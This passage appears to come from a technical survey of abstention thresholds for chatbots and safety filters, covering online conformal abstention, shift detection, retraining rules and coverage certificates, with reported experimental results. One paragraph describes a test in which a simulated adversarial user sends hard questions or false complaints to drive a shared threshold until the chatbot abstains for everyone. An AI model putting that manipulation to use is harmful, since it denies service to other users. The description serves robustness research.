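An error lowers the working target by 4.5 points and any other outcome raises it by 0.5, so nine questions without an error undo one mistake. Adding up the steps shows how far the error rate over $T$ questions can be from the target:

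$$\text{error rate} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

In the table, this is (0.10 − 0.025)/(0.05 × 5) = 0.3, the difference between the 40% error rate and the 10% target. If the chatbot abstains whenever the working target is zero or less, the working target can't fall below −4.5%. The error rate after 1,000 questions is therefore at most 10.3%, whatever the questions were.

This limits only the average error rate over time. A chatbot can make many mistakes in one week and compensate by abstaining in the next. Three errors in a row would take the working target from 10% to −3.5%, and the chatbot would then abstain on the next eight questions, however easy they were. A smaller step size avoids such swings but reacts more slowly to a real change. The average also includes questions the chatbot abstained on, so the error rate among those it answers can be higher.

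### What the operator never finds out

When a system abstains, it gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. The update rule therefore counts each abstention as no error, which loosens the threshold without evidence that it should be looser. If the rule ignored abstentions, a threshold strict enough to reject every question would never change.

People are more likely to report a safety filter's needless blocks than the harmful requests it misses. Someone whose harmless request is blocked can see that and appeal, but someone who gets help with a harmful plan has no reason to report it. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 200 requests in a month and misses 20 harmful ones. If half of the blocked users appeal and one miss comes to light, the operator sees 100 needless blocks and one miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the reported misses and blocks do about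 equal harm (99 against 100), while all the misses together do about ten times as much harm as all the blocks (1,980 against 200). An operator who relied on these reports would loosen the filter too far.

Reviewers can correct for this by labelling a random sample of both blocked and allowed requests. If they check 2% of requests, each error they find stands for about 50. But a 2% sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20 missed harms. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily near the threshold, but they then need to weight each case by one over its chance of selection.

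### Learning from partial feedback

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method for a chatbot that gets a thumbs up or down only on the answers it gives. ExAUL assigns a probability to each of 1,000 thresholds and draws one at random for every question. The chatbot answers if its confidence is at least as high as the threshold drawn. Because ExAUL sometimes draws a low threshold, the chatbot keeps answering some questions and getting feedback.

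For 30,000 questions and a 10% target, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for an abstention. With these losses, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of an error is below about 10.6%. This is stricter than necessary for an average error rate of 10%, since very safe answers could offset some riskier ones.

The method learns about several thresholds from one piece of feedback. Suppose it is equally likely to draw 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. It draws 0.6, and the chatbot answers a question with a confidence of 0.7. If the user marks the answer as wrong, the method also penalises 0.3, which would have led to the same answer. If it had drawn 0.9, the chatbot would have abstained, and the method would have had no feedback on 0.3 or 0.6. To make up for such rounds, it divides the loss by roughly 2/3, the chance of getting the feedback.

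ExAUL's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the chatbot's earlier decisions, but it is loose for realistic numbers of questions. If the chatbot answers half of 60,000 questions and the target error rate is 10%, the published bound only guarantees an error rate below about 20%, with 95% confidence.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. When the questions switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, the error rate rose sharply with a version that learned about only one threshold at a time, but stayed under control with ExAUL. They then varied the share of Natural Questions in a stream of 60,000 questions. The table shows the error rate among answers, where the target was 10%.

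| Order of questions | Model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| TriviaQA, then Natural Questions | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

ExAUL met the target error rate when most questions came from TriviaQA and usually missed it when most came from Natural Questions. Whatever the mix, 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. ExAUL therefore seems to have adapted only weakly to the harder questions, and the overall error rate depended mostly on the mix. Even when ExAUL met the target overall, the error rate on Natural Questions was about twice the target.

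In another test, a language model played a user who tried to cause errors. It first asked only difficult questions, which made ExAUL abstain so often that the error rate fell. It then mixed in easy questions, but the error rate stayed below the 20% target. The low error rate is good for safety, but the test also suggests that an attacker could make a chatbot excessively cautious. If all users share one threshold, the attacker could send difficult questions or false complaints until the chatbot abstains on everyone's questions.

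The feedback in the main tests came from a language model that could see the reference answers. Its ratings matched human labels on 91.7% of a sample of Natural Questions answers. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so their ratings are probably less accurate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles the data used to set its threshold, and apply a separate rule if it doesn't. RISA, for instance, keeps the model's own response when a request is too far from its training prompts. The check needs no labels, but it helps only if unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the system gets wrong.

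In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors of decision models based on Qwen3 could be predicted from the distance between each input's internal representation and its nearest neighbours in known data. The distance was almost useless, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.54 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and some familiar-looking knowledge questions led to confident mistakes.

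SHIFT-JEV therefore uses distance only to choose a threshold. It compares that threshold with a score from a separate classifier, which predicts errors from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options. For each known type of data, SHIFT-JEV uses Learn then Test to certify a threshold with 90% confidence that the error rate among answers is within the target. It has no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, where it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two datasets that stand in for a shift.

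The next table shows the results for a 10% target, averaged over nine kinds of shifted data and three training runs, which makes 27 tests per model.

| Method | 0.6B: answered | Error | Tests above 10% | 4B: answered | Error | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Trained score, one threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
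| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV's stricter threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

Training a better score helped the smaller model far more than treating unfamiliar inputs separately. Applying the stricter threshold to every input was the simplest precaution and led to the fewest missed targets. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

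The average error rates look better than they should because they apparently include a rate of zero for any dataset on which the model answered nothing. SHIFT-JEV never missed the 5% target, but it answered no shifted inputs with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one.

Operators can also monitor the whole stream of inputs. One standard detector, CUSUM, adds up small deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. When all the inputs came from a new subject area or half of them fitted none of the offered options, CUSUM on distance or on the risk score raised an alarm in 97% to 100% of streams, usually within about 13 inputs. It missed changes in how common each answer was, because each input still looked normal. Comparing the frequencies of the model's recent answers with their usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 inputs,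 but raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. Neither method would detect a change in policy if nothing else changed.

An operator can't tell from an alarm alone which threshold is safe. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, SHIFT-JEV switched to its stricter threshold after an alarm, but the error rate still exceeded 10% in 44% of streams with the smaller model and 84% with the larger one. For a simpler system that did not switch, the figures were 98% and 100%.

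### Recalibrating and retraining on fresh labels

The most direct way to adjust a threshold is to label a sample of the changed data and retune on it, because the operator doesn't need to know what caused the change. The sample should include questions on which the system currently abstains. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether the threshold is too strict.

SHIFT-JEV retrains its model when a labelled batch arrives, but keeps the new version only if it does better on held-out cases. It compares the number of cases that only the new version gets right with the number that only the old one gets right, and checks that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.10$). It also rejects the new version if accuracy on older data falls by more than 5 points.

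These rules correctly rejected retraining on unchanged data in every run. With the smaller model, they also accepted all three useful updates, and average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative. With the larger model, they rejected updates that improved accuracy on financial news by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 held-out cases were too few to confirm the gain. For example, correcting 12 errors and introducing 6 raises accuracy by 7.5 points, but $p$ is 0.12. A strict test for updates can therefore leave an outdated model in use.

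After retraining, Saeed and colleagues used 160 fresh labels to set a threshold for each new type of data. On CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, the old threshold was so cautious that it rejected every request. With the new threshold, the smaller model answered 44.5% of requests with 4.5% errors, and the larger model answered 67.0% with 3.5% errors.

The results were worse on other data. On financial news, the smaller model answered only about 5 of 400 questions and got 2 wrong, and the larger one answered about 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. On banking requests, both models abstained every time. Even on familiar data, the smaller model had an error rate of 11.6%, above the 10% target. These results come from one training run per model, but they show that 160 labels may be too few to adjust a threshold reliably.

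### Promising a low error rate and enough answers

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) requires a minimum coverage as well as an error limit, because a system can always meet an error limit by abstaining. The method uses labelled questions from the old data and unlabelled ones from the new data. It either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements with 95% confidence or certifies none.

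Some combinations of error limit and share of questions answered are impossible even with perfect knowledge. Suppose a chatbot has a 4% chance of error on 60% of new questions and a 25% chance on the rest. If at most 10% of its answers may be wrong, it can answer at most 84% of the questions, made up of all the easier ones and three fifths of the harder ones. Answering 90% is therefore impossible, and an operator who promises 80% still needs enough data to show that the promise holds.

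Let $s$ be the gap between the highest possible coverage and the promised coverage $\beta$. Let $\kappa$ be how far the error rate on borderline questions exceeds the limit. With $n$ labelled old questions and $m$ unlabelled new ones, the smallest gap at which the method can certify the promise is roughly

$$s \approx \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}}$$

if the weights are known. The labelled questions show whether the error rate is low enough, and the unlabelled ones show how many questions pass the threshold.

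In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. If the operator promises 80% coverage, the gap is 4 points and the first term requires about 22,000 labelled questions. If the operator promises 64%, the gap is 20 points and about 700 are enough. Promising less coverage can therefore greatly reduce the number of labelled questions needed. These totals leave out constant factors, so the ratio between them is more meaningful than the totals.

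Liu and colleagues compared several methods in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each:

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights (the practical method) | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Error limit without minimum coverage | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |
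| Protection against every bounded shift | 0 | 0 |

The methods with known and estimated weights never issued a false certificate. The comparison puts weighted conformal prediction and the method without minimum coverage at a disadvantage, because neither was designed to guarantee both requirements.

The practical method certified so few settings mainly because it had to estimate the weights. It divides inputs into groups chosen in advance and assumes that every input in a group has the same weight. In one setting, the method with known weights certified the threshold every time with 16,384 samples, while the practical one needed 1,048,576. The two methods also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may account for only part of the gap. Finer groups make the assumption more realistic but need more data. With about a million samples, the practical method succeeded every time with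 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8 and never with 16.

If the assumption about groups is wrong, the certificate can be false without any warning. Suppose the pharmacy treats all Polish questions as one group, but the new Polish questions are mostly about rare drugs that the chatbot gets wrong. The average weight for Polish questions would be right, but the estimated error rate would be too low.

The researchers also tested the practical method on real questions, with SQuAD as the old data and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, as the new data. They required at most 10% errors and at least 60% coverage. The method issued no certification in any of the 1,000 runs with Llama 3 8B or the 1,000 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

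The refusals were probably right. When Liu and colleagues checked the NewsQA labels afterwards, they estimated that Llama could answer only 5.0% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek 20.9%. More data would not have closed this gap. An operator would need a better model or a weaker guarantee. Taking the estimates at face value led to a claim of success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, but the actual error rate was about 28%.

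### Why knowing that a shift is bounded isn't enough

An operator might not know the weights but be confident that no kind of question has become more than twice as common. Liu and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to reliably certify that a system can meet both an error limit and a minimum coverage. In their example, both are set at 50%. For any amount of data, there is a case in which the system could meet both requirements with 25 points of coverage to spare, but any method with a valid guarantee fails to certify this at least half the time.

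As a simplified example, suppose there are ten billion possible questions, all equally common in the old data, and the chatbot gets half of them wrong with no recognisable pattern. In the new data, half of the questions have disappeared and the rest are twice as common. The chatbot could now be right every time or wrong every time, depending on which questions remain.

The operator has 10,000 labelled old questions and 10,000 unlabelled new ones. The operator can tell the two cases apart only if a question appears in both samples, and the expected number of such questions is 0.01. A method with 95% confidence must decline to certify the bad case at least 95% of the time. Because the harmless case almost always looks the same, the method must decline to certify it almost as often. A larger sample would eventually contain overlaps, but the problem would return if the number of possible questions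 were larger too.

Real questions usually have patterns. A chatbot that gets one question about a rare drug wrong is more likely to get similar ones wrong. Methods such as grouping rely on these patterns, but their guarantees are only as reliable as the assumption that questions in a group are alike.

The proof applies when all the labels come from the old data, so labelling new data avoids the problem. Suppose the operator labels 500 random new questions, and a threshold chosen beforehand accepts 350 of them with 20 errors. The operator can then conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% and the coverage above 60%, without assuming anything about how the data changed. This conclusion holds only while new questions resemble that sample, and labelling is harder when errors are rare or experts disagree about what counts as harmful.

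A developer can't prove from old labels alone that a system will stay safe and rarely be needlessly cautious after every moderate change in the data. The developer can promise a low error rate and let the system abstain as often as necessary, or promise a minimum number of answers and accept more errors. To promise both, the developer has to state which changes the guarantee covers or keep collecting labels from the people who use the system.
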